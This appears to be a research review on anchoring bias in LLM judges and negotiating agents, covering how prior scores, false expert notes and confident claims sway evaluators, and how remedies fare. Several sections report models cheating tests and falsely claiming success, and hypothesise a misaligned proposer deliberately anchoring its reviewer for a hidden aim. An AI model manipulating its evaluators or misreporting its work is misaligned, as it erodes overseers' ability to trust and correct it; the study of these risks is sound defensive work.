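An anchor could shift the probabilities behind a model's written answer without changing the answer itself. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, therefore calculated the probability that each of six small open models gave to every answer from 0% to 100% on questions like the one about African countries in the United Nations. Replacing a low anchor with a high one usually raised the probability-weighted average answer, but the size of the increase varied widely between models.

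Valencia-Clavijo then estimated how much the anchor contributed by running all 16 combinations of four parts of the prompt, with each part either present or blank. Larger shifts in the answer did not always come with larger contributions from the anchor. The method traces the shift to parts of the prompt but does not show what happens inside the network. The models, which include GPT-2, are also far weaker than anything a developer would now use as an evaluator.

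*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) repeated the dice experiment on sentencing with the decision model Jev. It told Jev that two dice had added up to some number, then gave it a shoplifting case. Jev's average sentence was 6.25 months after a 3 and 6.55 months after a 9, a difference of 0.30 months. In the original study with lawyers, the same two numbers produced a difference of 2.53 months.

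Dividing by the six-month gap between the anchors gives a weight of 0.05 for Jev and 0.42 for the lawyers. The comparison favors Jev, however, because the lawyers' dice represented a prosecutor's demand, whereas Jev's dice were unrelated to the case. Jev's answers also had to lie between 3 and 9 months.

### Other opinions and the first proposal to arrive

In systems with several agents, the judge may also read what other agents said about a piece of work. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had six models rate the same answers from 1 to 5, with and without the views of six invented people. On average, the judges reacted to these views in opposite directions.

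The effects were small for the two commercial models. If GPT-5.4-mini had a 50% chance of rating an answer 4 or higher, seeing six correct opinions would lower that chance to about 46%, and six wrong ones would raise it to about 54%. GPT-4o shifted in the same direction by about half as much. Mistral 7B shifted in the opposite direction, from the same starting point to about 65% with correct opinions and 35% with wrong ones. The measure does not record whether the rated answer agreed with the opinions, so it cannot show whether any judge was following them.

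Guerra and colleagues also found that the four open models among the judges gave correct answers a 4 or 5 only 73% of the time when relying on their own knowledge, compared with 98% when the prompt included the right answer. Judges that aren't given the right answer are often uncertain, which should make them easier to anchor.

The order in which proposals arrive can matter far more. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a Microsoft simulation of a market in which AI agents buy meals and building work from other agents. The buying agents chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first in some conditions. GPT-4.1, the least affected model, took the first 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time when hiring contractors.

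This looks more like stopping early than anchoring, which is what Bansal and colleagues call it. Agents that always took the first proposal never waited to compare it with another, so it could not distort their view of later ones. Position in a list of search results, which an agent sees all at once, made little difference to GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. An evaluator that can approve a plan as soon as it arrives would favour the fastest proposer. Withholding the plans until all have arrived would remove that advantage, though a high figure in one plan could still affect how the evaluator judges the others.

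*PriceBench* (2026) tests the preferences of booking agents newer than the buying agents in that study. A model must first pass a check for sensitivity to the order of the options, because otherwise its choices might reflect that order and not its preferences.

### Favourable claims and self-reported scores

A strategic proposer would attach a high score to its own work. Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment cannot show whether that would succeed, because its prior scores were low (none was above 3.99) and appeared to come from an earlier evaluation rather than from the proposer. A judge might discount a proposer's score for its own work, or it might treat that score like any other number in the prompt.

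Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested both favourable and unfavourable notes. Their judges could check an agent's work by running code, querying databases and inspecting files. Before the judge began, a false note said that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and found either that it met all the requirements or that it left some unmet. The note always contradicted the verdict the judge had reached without it.

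Depending on the judge and the type of task, such notes overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts. Two of the four judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, are newer than all eight that Kapetanovic and colleagues tested, though newer versions of both now exist. Notes claiming failure were more effective on four of the five sets of tasks. The exception was a set of fixes to real software bugs, where notes claiming success overturned more correct verdicts, which is a problem for anyone using an LLM judge to approve a coding agent's changes.

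Brown and colleagues classified 67% of Sonnet's harmful reversals and 75% of Opus's as cases where the judge checked the work, reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had migrated correctly but still failed the migration because the note said an expert had found it incomplete. It is reasonable to trust an expert to some extent, but not to keep doing so after checking the facts and finding otherwise.

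The source and wording of the note also mattered. In a separate test with Sonnet, claims from a domain expert had the largest effect and claims from another LLM judge had the smallest. A proposer praising itself would presumably carry less authority than an expert, but even a remark by someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about one in ten correct verdicts.

With a one-line instruction not to defer to earlier reviews, Sonnet reversed 5% of correct verdicts instead of 18%. But it also corrected fewer wrong verdicts in response to the notes, 12% instead of 30%.

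In the marketplace experiment, some businesses added invented awards or customer reviews to their descriptions. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly ignored these, while GPT-4o and two small open models sent more of their money to the businesses that lied.

Self-reported scores do the most damage when the evaluator takes them at face value. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) simulates a program that assigns each task to whichever of ten agents reports the highest quality. Three agents exaggerate their quality by 0.35 to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they receive all the work. Output quality averages 0.55, compared with 0.68 when the program picks agents at random and 0.95 when it uses their true quality. The program follows a fixed rule that puts a weight of 1 on the claimed score, so the result shows how much harm such trust can do, but not how an LLM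 judge would behave.

*LDP* (2026), which describes a protocol for passing work between models, has some evidence on language models themselves. When a model combined several answers, accurate information about each answer's source and confidence did not significantly improve the result, and noisy information made it worse.

The closest test of a proposer's own claims is Advani (2026), *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. Advani studied customer-service agents that told a customer a refund had gone through when the database showed no refund. Five LLM judges read transcripts and decided whether the agent had completed the task. Advani measured how often a judge was more suspicious of a false claim of success than of a true one. The highest score for any judge under any instructions was 64%, compared with 50% for guessing.

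Judges gave much more credit to agents that sounded confident. When two agents had both failed, but one claimed success and the other admitted failure, the judges rated the honest one as the worse failure in roughly 70% to 82% of comparisons. Part of this gap is reasonable, since an agent that says it failed is nearly always right about that.

Deleting the agent's closing message helped four of the five judges, but only slightly. The figure for the best of them rose from 58% to 64%. The judges also did poorly on a second set of tasks in which the agents wrote no closing message, so confident language cannot be the only reason they failed.

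Advani also ran a small test that changed only how the agent described its work. Rewriting an honest admission of failure as a confident report of success changed the judge's verdict in roughly 20% to 25% of cases. The rewritten reports were lies, so the test shows that a proposer's false claims can sway judges, but it doesn't show that a high opening figure would.

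## Would an AI proposer learn to anchor its evaluator?

LLM judges give weight to earlier scores, experts' verdicts and confident claims, so a proposer could often gain by choosing what the judge sees first. It could come to do this in three ways. A person could instruct it to anchor. Training that rewards approval could make inflated figures more common without the model intending it. Or a misaligned model could work out that a high figure would serve its own aim and deliberately ask for it.

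The reviewer in the computing example would see the same request for 1,000 hours in each case, though the remedies differ. An operator can delete an instruction and a developer can change a reward, but a model that anchors for its own ends may look for another tactic once this one stops working.

### Instructions to anchor

One sentence in a prompt is enough to instruct a model to anchor. A company whose agent sells to other companies has an ordinary commercial reason to write that sentence, and researchers have already run experiments with sellers instructed this way. Such a model faithfully serves whoever wrote the prompt, and the evaluator on the other side is worse off.

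Programmers can also build anchoring into negotiation software. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra et al., November 2026) describes a tournament in a simulated freight market. Nine programs negotiated both as shippers, who buy transport, and as carriers, who sell it. Several of the hand-written programs opened with an ambitious price, an idea the researchers took from studies of human negotiators.

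An ambitious opening did not guarantee a good price. The simplest program, playing a carrier, opened above the going rate and then conceded on a fixed schedule. In a balanced market, it ended up an average of $46 below the going rate, the worst result of the nine. Presumably its concessions gave away whatever the opening had gained. A proposer doesn't have to make concessions if its evaluator can only approve or refuse.

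### A buyer that learned to open low

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose a developer trains the model in the computing example and scores it by the hours it obtains. If the reviewer reacts as in the earlier illustration, training would shift the model's requests toward the peak at 1,400 hours, even if the model had no concept of an anchor.

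An experiment from April 2026 shows something similar in bargaining. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a mid-sized model, Qwen3-30B, to buy products from a seller run by an untrained copy of the same model. Neither side knew the other's limit. When they reached a deal, the buyer's reward was:

reward = (budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

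When a profitable deal was possible, the reward ranged from 0 for paying the whole budget to 1 for paying only the seller's cost. Failing to agree earned 0, and offering more than the budget or breaking the required format earned −1. The reward did not include a term for opening with a low offer.

The prompt set the goal of getting the lowest possible price and did not mention anchoring. It included a worked example in which a buyer offers $10 for an item listed at $15 and says their budget is tight, so the model did not have to come up with the idea of opening below the list price. But the untrained model had the same prompt and still opened close to its full budget.

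Training ran for 60 rounds of 512 negotiations each. The buyer's opening offers fell sharply in the first dozen rounds, then became so low that sellers kept refusing and fewer negotiations ended in a deal. Between rounds 20 and 30, the buyer raised its opening offers slightly and the deal rate recovered. After that, it opened lower again while still closing about 90% of the feasible deals, which Liu and colleagues attribute to better persuasion. The early rounds look like a trial-and-error search for the best anchor.

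| Buyer | Reward | Deals reached | Share of the available gain in completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 0.01 | 73% | 24% |
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.77 | 92% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 0.40 | 92% | 44% |

The increase in reward overstates how much the bargaining itself improved, because the untrained buyer exceeded its budget about 10% of the time and incurred a penalty. The share of the gain is a fairer measure, and it more than tripled.

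Two transcripts show the change. In both, a buyer with a budget of $56 negotiated for a cologne that was listed at $70 and cost the seller $23.24. The untrained buyer opened at $50. When the seller asked for $60, the buyer offered $56, said this was its maximum, and got the cologne at that price. The trained buyer opened at $10, and the seller replied that it couldn't go below $30. The buyer offered $25, the seller suggested $35, and they settled on $30 after the buyer claimed it could go no higher, although it had another $26 to spend.

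The seller's first reply fell from $60 to $30 when the buyer's opening offer fell from $50 to $10, which is consistent with anchoring. But a low opening can get the buyer a lower price even from a seller with no bias. A seller won't take less than the buyer has already offered, so opening at $50 rules out every lower price. A very low offer also suggests that the buyer doesn't value the product much, which gives the seller a reason to ask for less. Liu and colleagues describe the low openings as anchors but did not run a test that separates anchoring from these other explanations, such as telling some sellers that the opening offer was a random number.

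Requests for approval would raise the same difficulty. Evaluators seldom grant more than a proposer asks for, so a proposer that doesn't know the evaluator's own estimate can reduce the risk of getting too little by asking for a lot. Training could therefore teach a proposer to pad its requests even if anchoring had no effect on its evaluators.

The trained buyer's tactics also worked on GPT-5.4, a stronger seller that it had never faced. It earned a reward of 0.41, compared with 0.18 when GPT-5.4 played both sides, although it reached fewer deals (75% compared with 91%). It earned only 0.12 when the researchers instructed the original seller to refuse almost every offer.

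A different reward can produce the opposite habit. In the freight tournament, one program had trained with a penalty of 0.5 for failing to agree and 0.15 for losing the deal to a rival. In a round the researchers traced, this program opened as a shipper at about 94% of the most it could pay, and the carrier accepted at once. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the information the program received in training and in the tournament, but the penalties would also have pushed it toward high opening offers. A proposer that loses nothing when an evaluator refuses has more reason to learn to make ambitious requests than one that is penalized for each refusal.

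### How closely results follow the opening

Other experiments measured the link between opening offers and results in models not specially trained to bargain. The cleanest evidence comes from AgoraBench, a set of simulated markets in which the researchers could set the opening price. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026) had three models buy a camera under three conditions.

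| Buyer | Average price when the seller opened at $550 | When the seller opened at $520 | When the buyer opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $445 | $432 | $423 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470 | $455 | $435 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481 | $476 | $486 |

All three buyers, which were old models, paid less when the seller opened lower. Dividing the change in price by the $30 change in the opening offer gives weights of 0.42, 0.49 and 0.18, roughly similar to the 0.31 for German judges. The comparison is only rough, because a seller that starts lower may also accept a lower final price, whatever the buyer thinks the camera is worth. Letting the buyer open helped two of the models and slightly hurt the third.

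The link looks even stronger in supply contracts, but it is harder to interpret there. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew whether demand would be high or low had to agree on a quantity and a payment with a seller who didn't. When the buyer made the first offer, the correlation was 0.91 between the first and final quantities and 0.86 between the first and final payments.

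Demand probably explains much of this. Buyers with high demand opened at 78 units on average and those with low demand at 42. A buyer with more customers would usually end up with a larger order wherever it opened, so the correlations could be high even if opening offers had no influence.

Going first made almost no difference. Buyers captured 54.1% of the gain when they opened and 52.8% when the seller did, in line with the near-zero corrected estimates for people. The content of the first offer may matter more. Gemini 3 Pro claimed 82% to 92% of the gain in its first offers without being told what to offer. Against GPT-5.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, it ended up with 67% of the gain as a buyer and 48% as a seller, more than either model got in the same role. Liang and Xu did not vary the first offers independently of the models' other behavior, so Gemini may instead have done well because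 it conceded slowly.

All 1,440 negotiations between those three models ended in a deal, so Gemini never lost a deal by opening ambitiously. A model may therefore be less likely than a person to reject a proposer that asks for a lot.

### Models that fail to use what they know

There is good evidence that many models are poor strategists. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the price and nine other terms of a car sale. In some negotiations, one side received a ranked list of what the other side wanted. The models' written reasoning showed that they understood these preferences early and accurately.

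They gained little from this knowledge. On a scale where 0 is as good as walking away and 1 is the ideal contract, sellers averaged 0.45 when neither side had a list. When only the seller had one, the seller's average fell to 0.40 and the buyer's rose from 0.65 to 0.72. The informed sellers mostly used the list to offer what the buyers wanted. Requiring both sides to pair each concession with a demand did not make the agreements more efficient.

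Opening prices still seemed to matter. In 123 of these negotiations, the final price followed the first price proposed much more closely than it did how much either side cared about price. This is only a correlation, because Cosentino and colleagues did not assign the opening prices, but it suggests that the models responded to anchors without exploiting them.

Some models also open the same way whatever their bargaining position. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared how people and four small OpenAI models bargained over a house. The seller would accept $225,000 or more and the buyer would pay up to $235,000, but neither knew the other's limit. People's offers centred on about $230,000, while all four models, as buyers, started from about $225,000. In further tests, the models tended to open near one end of the range whether they had good alternatives or bad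 ones.

Two of the four models typically settled at $225,000, the best price a buyer could get, although Shah and colleagues treat the buyers' rigid openings as a failure. The weakness was in the sellers, some of whom disclosed their minimum early despite instructions to keep it secret. Always opening low can evidently work well against a counterpart that gives way.

Other failures are harder to defend. Oh and colleagues describe a negotiation in which GPT-4o-mini offered $480, lowered its offer to $475 and then $450, and then went back to $480. In the freight tournament, nine language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters faced the two strongest programs in 36 comparisons. The models lost 32, and the other four were inconclusive. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, earned the highest average profit of any shipper, but its lead could have been due to chance. Another model almost never completed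 a deal because it ran too slowly on the researchers' computer to answer in time.

None of the models in the tournament was close to the frontier, so we can't infer much from it about what the strongest models can now do. A model also doesn't need much strategic skill at first to learn to anchor. The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained initially volunteered its maximum price.

### From bargaining to approval

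In these bargaining experiments, both sides had a stake in the price. Nobody appears to have trained a proposer to win approval and then measured whether its opening figures rose. The closest evidence is that current models overstate their work.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, collects examples of models cheating or overstating their results. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Both models now have successors. The paper also cites reports of models overselling incomplete work, and notes that such behaviour seems to get worse on harder tasks.

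A reviewer can catch many of these false claims by running the tests, but such tests don't reveal an inflated request. If developers penalise the lies they detect but not padded figures, training could shift a proposer from lying to padding.

Bowkis and colleagues make a broader argument that supports this worry, about research tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They argue that training on human approval teaches a model to produce work that looks correct to its reviewers. This improves the work where reviewers judge well, but where they judge badly, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones they are least likely to notice, even if the model isn't scheming. The argument is theoretical and they don't mention anchoring, but anchoring fits it well because evaluators can be anchored without noticing, like the lawyers who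 threw dice.

Training on approval could also make inflated figures more common even when evaluators dislike them. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) studied how training on preferences can amplify an unwanted habit. The researchers first taught a small model to respond to certain prompts with either a good answer that mentioned the word "AI" or a worse one that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers trained the small model on those rankings.

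Between answers with similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79% of the time. But the better answers usually contained the word, and a ranking doesn't record why one answer beat another. After training, the share of answers containing "AI" rose from 19% to 100%. When the researchers removed the link between the word and the quality of the answer, the word did not become more common.

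They repeated the experiment with nine other habits, including requests for more resources. This time they drew up to 16 answers from the model, without retraining it, and kept the one that scored highest under a reward model, a program trained to predict the rankings. All nine habits became more common.

In the computing example, a model's most detailed and careful plans might happen to request the most hours. Reviewers who approve those plans for their quality would then train the model to request more hours. Hahm and colleagues created the link between habit and quality themselves, so their experiments show that training can amplify such a link but not how often one arises naturally. Their model also did not choose the habit in order to influence its own training.

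### Anchoring for a hidden aim

No study has shown a model anchoring an approver in order to reach a hidden aim. The buyers and sellers in the bargaining experiments pursued goals the researchers gave them, and the false reports of finished work do not show that a model had a further purpose.

Models sometimes misrepresent their position when they have a reason to. Shah and colleagues found that o4-mini invented an alternative offer in 7% of its negotiations, compared with 3% for people. In the supply contracts, buyers with high demand could gain by posing as buyers with low demand, and Liang and Xu classified an average of 14% of those buyers' turns as attempts to do so. But the buyers tried it least when, in theory, they should have tried it most, so they were not calculating its value very well.

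Research on AI persuasion leaves the same gap. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in donations as professional canvassers. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) found that eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot shifted opinions by 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 21. Strategic anchoring, which neither study isolates, falls somewhere between covert and open persuasion, since the evaluator can see the figure but not the reason for it.

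Researchers could test this directly by having a model submit requests for computing time to a reviewer. They would vary whether the model has a private incentive to get more time and whether they tell it that the reviewer will see its figure before forming an estimate. If the model anchors deliberately, it should pad its requests most when both conditions hold. If the padding is just a habit from training, the amount would probably be about the same every time.

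## Do warnings, longer reasoning or further research protect the evaluator?

A reviewer who suspects that a request for 1,000 hours is too high has usually read the figure already. They can still think for longer, list reasons why the figure might be wrong, look for their own evidence, or remind themselves that proposers exaggerate. Researchers have tested all these remedies, but mostly on people estimating prices or answering hard questions, and on language models bargaining over second-hand goods.

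### Warnings and prizes

Warning people about anchoring does very little. In 1996 experiments by Timothy Wilson and colleagues, a number still shifted people's answers after the researchers had told them that it might, and in which direction. Offering a prize for the best estimate didn't help either. Waiting may not help much. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes a study in which an anchor still shifted estimates a week after people had considered it.

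Mussweiler and Strack (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, suggest why warnings fail. To correct a judgment, people have to know how far the anchor has moved it as well as which way. In the weighted-average model, a reviewer could recover their own estimate like this:

v = (judgment − wa) / (1 − w)

Suppose the reviewer in the computing example settles on 640 hours after reading a request for 1,000. If they know their weight on the anchor is 0.4, they can work back to an unanchored estimate of 400 hours. If they think it is 0.2, they get 550, and if they think it is 0.5, they get 280. Nobody can observe the weight they place on an anchor, so a warned reviewer could easily correct too little, or correct too much and give an honest proposer too few hours.

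Motivation seems to reduce anchoring when effort can produce the answer. In a 1983 study by Arie Kruglanski and Tallie Freund, people who expected others to evaluate their judgments anchored less. Mussweiler and Strack point out that those participants were judging combinations of events, whose probability anyone can calculate from the individual probabilities. Similarly, if a plan has ten independent steps that each have a 95% chance of success, a reviewer can multiply those chances to get about 60% for the whole plan. A reviewer has no such calculation for how many hours a new kind of experiment needs.

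### Buyers that expected a high opening

A warning helped language models more than it helped Wilson's participants, although the models' warning came with advice. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models bargain over 161 items from Craigslist, a classified-ads site. Each pair of models bargained over every item twice in each of three conditions, for 322 negotiations per condition. In the baseline condition, neither side's prompt mentioned anchoring. In the second, the seller was instructed to exploit the anchoring effect by opening above its target price, but not told how far above. The third kept that instruction and also warned the buyer about it.

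The researchers scored each buyer with this formula:

utility = (buyer's limit − agreed price) / (buyer's limit − buyer's target)

A buyer's utility was 1 if it paid its target price and 0 if it paid its limit, which lay 70% of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's. Takenami and colleagues used the limit only for scoring and never showed it to the buyers, so many of them paid more than the limit and had negative utility. The last column below gives the utility that the warning restored as a fraction of the utility that buyers had lost to the anchoring seller.

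| Buyer | Baseline | Seller told to anchor | Buyer also warned | Share of the loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.41 | −0.35 | 16% |
| GPT-4 | 0.20 | −0.34 | −0.21 | 24% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.42 | −0.21 | −0.02 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.02 | −0.39 | −0.19 | 49% |
| o1 | 0.21 | −0.19 | 0.01 | 50% |
| QwQ 32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.30 | All |

The first four models bargained against copies of themselves, while o1 faced GPT-4o and QwQ faced Qwen2.5. All six buyers did worse against a seller instructed to anchor, and the warning helped all six recover some of their loss. GPT-4o recovered the least, about a sixth of its loss.

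The buyer's prompt explained the anchoring effect, warned that the seller would open above its real target, and recommended three tactics: keeping its own target in mind, answering with a low counteroffer, and asking the seller to justify the price. The experiment can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the tactics. Since warnings alone failed with people, the tactics may well have accounted for most of the benefit.

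Anchoring alone also does not explain the losses. In one pair of negotiations over an apartment, the baseline seller opened at $2,550 and settled for $2,150, while the anchoring seller opened at $2,750 and settled for $2,450. The opening rose by $200 but the final price rose by $300. If the buyer had simply averaged their own estimate with the anchor, the final price could not have risen by more than the opening did. The anchoring seller also conceded more slowly and offered to look into including some utilities. To keep negotiations from failing, the researchers had also told buyers that they could pay more for a really good item or for extras.

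Takenami and colleagues gave each agent a random personality, with traits such as "very timid" or "very bold". They found no significant link between a buyer's personality and how much it lost, so telling an evaluator to be disagreeable probably wouldn't protect it much.

These buyers had a target price in their prompts, but a reviewer who has no figure in mind before reading the request can't follow the advice to keep to it. All six models are now old, and a seller instructed to anchor is quite different from a proposer with its own aims.

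### Satisfied buyers

After each negotiation, the models answered a 16-question survey that psychologists use to measure satisfaction with a negotiation. Takenami and colleagues examined 50 cases in which GPT-4o played both sides. In 32 of them, the buyer was more satisfied after facing an anchoring seller than in the baseline, even though it had paid more. Takenami and colleagues suggest that the buyer saw the seller's retreat from a high opening price as its own success.

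The average differences were small. GPT-4o buyers rated the bargaining process 5.30 out of 7 in the baseline condition and 5.42 when the seller anchored. Satisfaction with the outcome hardly changed for GPT-4 and Qwen2.5, although utility fell by 0.54 for GPT-4 and 0.41 for Qwen2.5. An operator who relied on an evaluator's satisfaction to detect bad deals would therefore have missed these losses.

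In the studies that Petrowsky and colleagues pooled, people who received ambitious offers were less satisfied, and their anger sometimes ended the negotiation. These models showed no sign of a similar reaction.

### When the proposer knows about the warning

In Takenami and colleagues' simulations, the sellers received the same instructions whether or not the buyer was warned. A real proposer may learn that its evaluators expect exaggeration and respond by exaggerating more.

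Human advisers used strategic anchoring in experiments on conflicts of interest. Relias Media's *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy* describes one by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, in which 146 students at Carnegie Mellon University acted as advisers or estimators and valued the cash in six jars. Some advisers earned more when the estimators guessed high, and some of those advisers had to disclose this incentive.

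In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), advisers who disclosed their conflict of interest exaggerated more, and estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. So estimators earned less with disclosure than without it, while advisers earned more. The researchers give two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Advisers felt morally free to mislead estimators they had warned, and they also inflated their figures to offset the discount they expected.

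In the weighted-average model, a warning can lower the weight on the anchor and still leave the evaluator worse off. With a weight of 0.4, a request for 1,000 hours moves the reviewer's judgment from 400 hours to 640. Suppose a notice that the proposer is rewarded for obtaining hours cuts the weight to 0.3, and the proposer responds by asking for 1,400. The reviewer's judgment is then 0.7 × 400 + 0.3 × 1,400 = 700 hours.

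Later experiments found less harm to the people receiving advice. Cain and his co-authors re-examined both of the advisers' motives in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), and Sunita Sah ran a direct replication in 2019. Like Cain and colleagues, Sah found little or no sign that disclosure made recipients' estimates higher or less accurate, but it also did not make them discount the advice more. On this evidence, disclosure does not protect recipients, though it does not clearly hurt them.

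Disclosure can also create social pressure. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah) reports that people who learn of an adviser's conflict of interest trust the advice less but feel more pressure to follow it, presumably because refusing would look like an accusation. A reviewer will probably feel less of this pressure when the adviser is a program.

Some laboratory experiments have found that disclosing a conflict of interest works. Others suggest that feedback, sanctions and professional norms can prevent disclosure from backfiring. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. A request for too many hours is rarely so obviously dishonest. Deck and Tracy also used jars of coins, but their advisers had reputations to protect.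 Their paper, *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, concludes that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

The paid advisers in these studies resemble a misaligned proposer more closely than the sellers in the price simulations do, because they had their own reason to push the estimate up. But the advisers were all people, and a language model may not need to feel morally free before it exaggerates. It could still learn to exaggerate strategically from training that rewards it for the hours it obtains.

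### Longer reasoning

Two of the buyers in Takenami and colleagues' study, o1 and QwQ, were reasoning models. Reasoning alone didn't protect o1, which lost 0.40 to the anchoring seller without a warning, about as much as GPT-4o. QwQ lost 0.26, significantly less than the 0.41 that Qwen2.5 lost in the same comparison.

Reasoning helped more when the buyer was warned about anchoring: o1's loss fell to 0.20 and QwQ's disappeared, while GPT-4o still lost 0.32. Takenami and colleagues also compared 50 pairs of negotiations in which warned buyers faced the same opening price, and o1 paid less than GPT-4o in 35 of them. In one pair, the seller asked $2,850 for the apartment. GPT-4o settled at $2,400, while o1 kept pressing toward its target and paid $1,950. Some of that difference is ordinary bargaining skill, since o1 also beat GPT-4o when the seller had not been told to anchor.

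The comparison between QwQ and Qwen2.5 is the more informative because QwQ is a further-trained version of Qwen2.5. But the extra training changed more than the length of the model's reasoning, and the researchers did not vary how long either model reasoned. In the experiments on earlier scores, a single LLM judge's ratings became more anchored when it reasoned step by step.

Evidence from people is also mixed. Mussweiler and colleagues cite research in which people anchored more when they had more information available while comparing a quantity with the anchor. Sad people, who tend to think in more detail, also anchored more than people in a neutral mood. If the comparison brings to mind facts that support the anchor, a longer comparison should bring up more of them. But *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found that mental load strengthened anchoring, which suggests that being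 free to think reduces it. These results may be compatible if anchoring depends more on what people think about than on how long they think.

### Arguing against the figure

*First offers as anchors* (Adam Galinsky and Thomas Mussweiler, 2001) reports three negotiation experiments in which the side that made the first offer got the better deal, whether it was buying or selling. The advantage disappeared when the other side thought about what its opponent would do without a deal, the worst terms its opponent would accept, or its own target.

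There may have been little first-mover advantage to remove, since Petrowsky and colleagues' best estimates of it were close to zero after correcting for publication bias. The advice is still easy to follow. In the computing example, the reviewer would ask for the fewest hours the experiment would need, or what the project would do if the request were refused. However, a reviewer who puts those questions to the model will get more figures from the same source as the request. A target that the reviewer sets only after reading the request may also already be too high.

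Another method, called considering the opposite, is to list reasons why the figure is wrong. Mussweiler and Strack tested it on 60 German car experts, 44 mechanics and 16 dealers, all with more than five years' experience. An experimenter drove up in a ten-year-old Opel Kadett with a dent and asked whether it was worth repairing. He told some experts he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 marks and told others about 5,000. He asked whether that was too high or too low, and then what the car was really worth. Before the last question, he told half of the experts that a friend disagreed with the figure and asked them for reasons against it.

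| Experimenter's figure | Average estimate, no reasons asked for | Average estimate after giving reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 marks | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 marks | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| Difference | 1,043 | 347 |

Dividing these differences by the 2,200 marks between the two anchors gives a weight of 0.47 for experts who gave no reasons and 0.16 for those who did. The reduction is large, and the experts had the car in front of them. But each group contained only 15 people, and the result passed the usual threshold for significance by a small margin. The experts who gave reasons had also just heard that someone else disagreed with the figure, which may have influenced them apart from any reasons they thought of.

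In a second experiment, 31 students estimated how likely Chancellor Helmut Kohl was to win the next election and how likely Oskar Lafontaine was to become the opposition's candidate. They first compared each chance with 20% or 80%, figures they believed a random device had chosen. Some then listed three reasons for thinking the event likely, some listed three reasons against, and the rest listed none.

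Students who gave reasons why the event would happen made higher estimates, and those who gave reasons why it would not made lower ones, whichever anchor they had seen. But the gap between estimates after high and low anchors did not change significantly. It was 0.76 standard deviations for students who gave no reasons, 0.77 for those who gave reasons for the event happening, and 0.41 for those who gave reasons against. With ten or eleven students per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real reduction in the gap.

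If the effects simply add up, listing objections pushes the judgment the other way without weakening the anchor's pull. A reviewer who gives three reasons against a request for 1,000 hours might end up near 400 again, but only by luck. The same reasons could lead the reviewer to cut an honest request for 600 hours to less than the job needs. Mussweiler and Strack acknowledge that considering the opposite can make an accurate judgment worse.

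Listing reasons against a figure probably works less well when the figure sounds reasonable. The car experts gave an average of 2.67 reasons against the high price but only 1.33 against the low one, which was closer to their own valuations. A proposer that pads its figure moderately gives the evaluator less to object to.

The Program on Negotiation's article on first offers says that looking for neglected facts helps because an anchor draws attention to some facts and away from others. A low price, for example, leads a mechanic to notice a car's worn belts and ailing clutch instead of its low mileage and clean interior. This account of anchoring is disputed, but looking for neglected facts may be useful even if the account is wrong.

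In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tried a related method on people judging a language model's answers. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four difficult two-choice questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on three of the four. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers.

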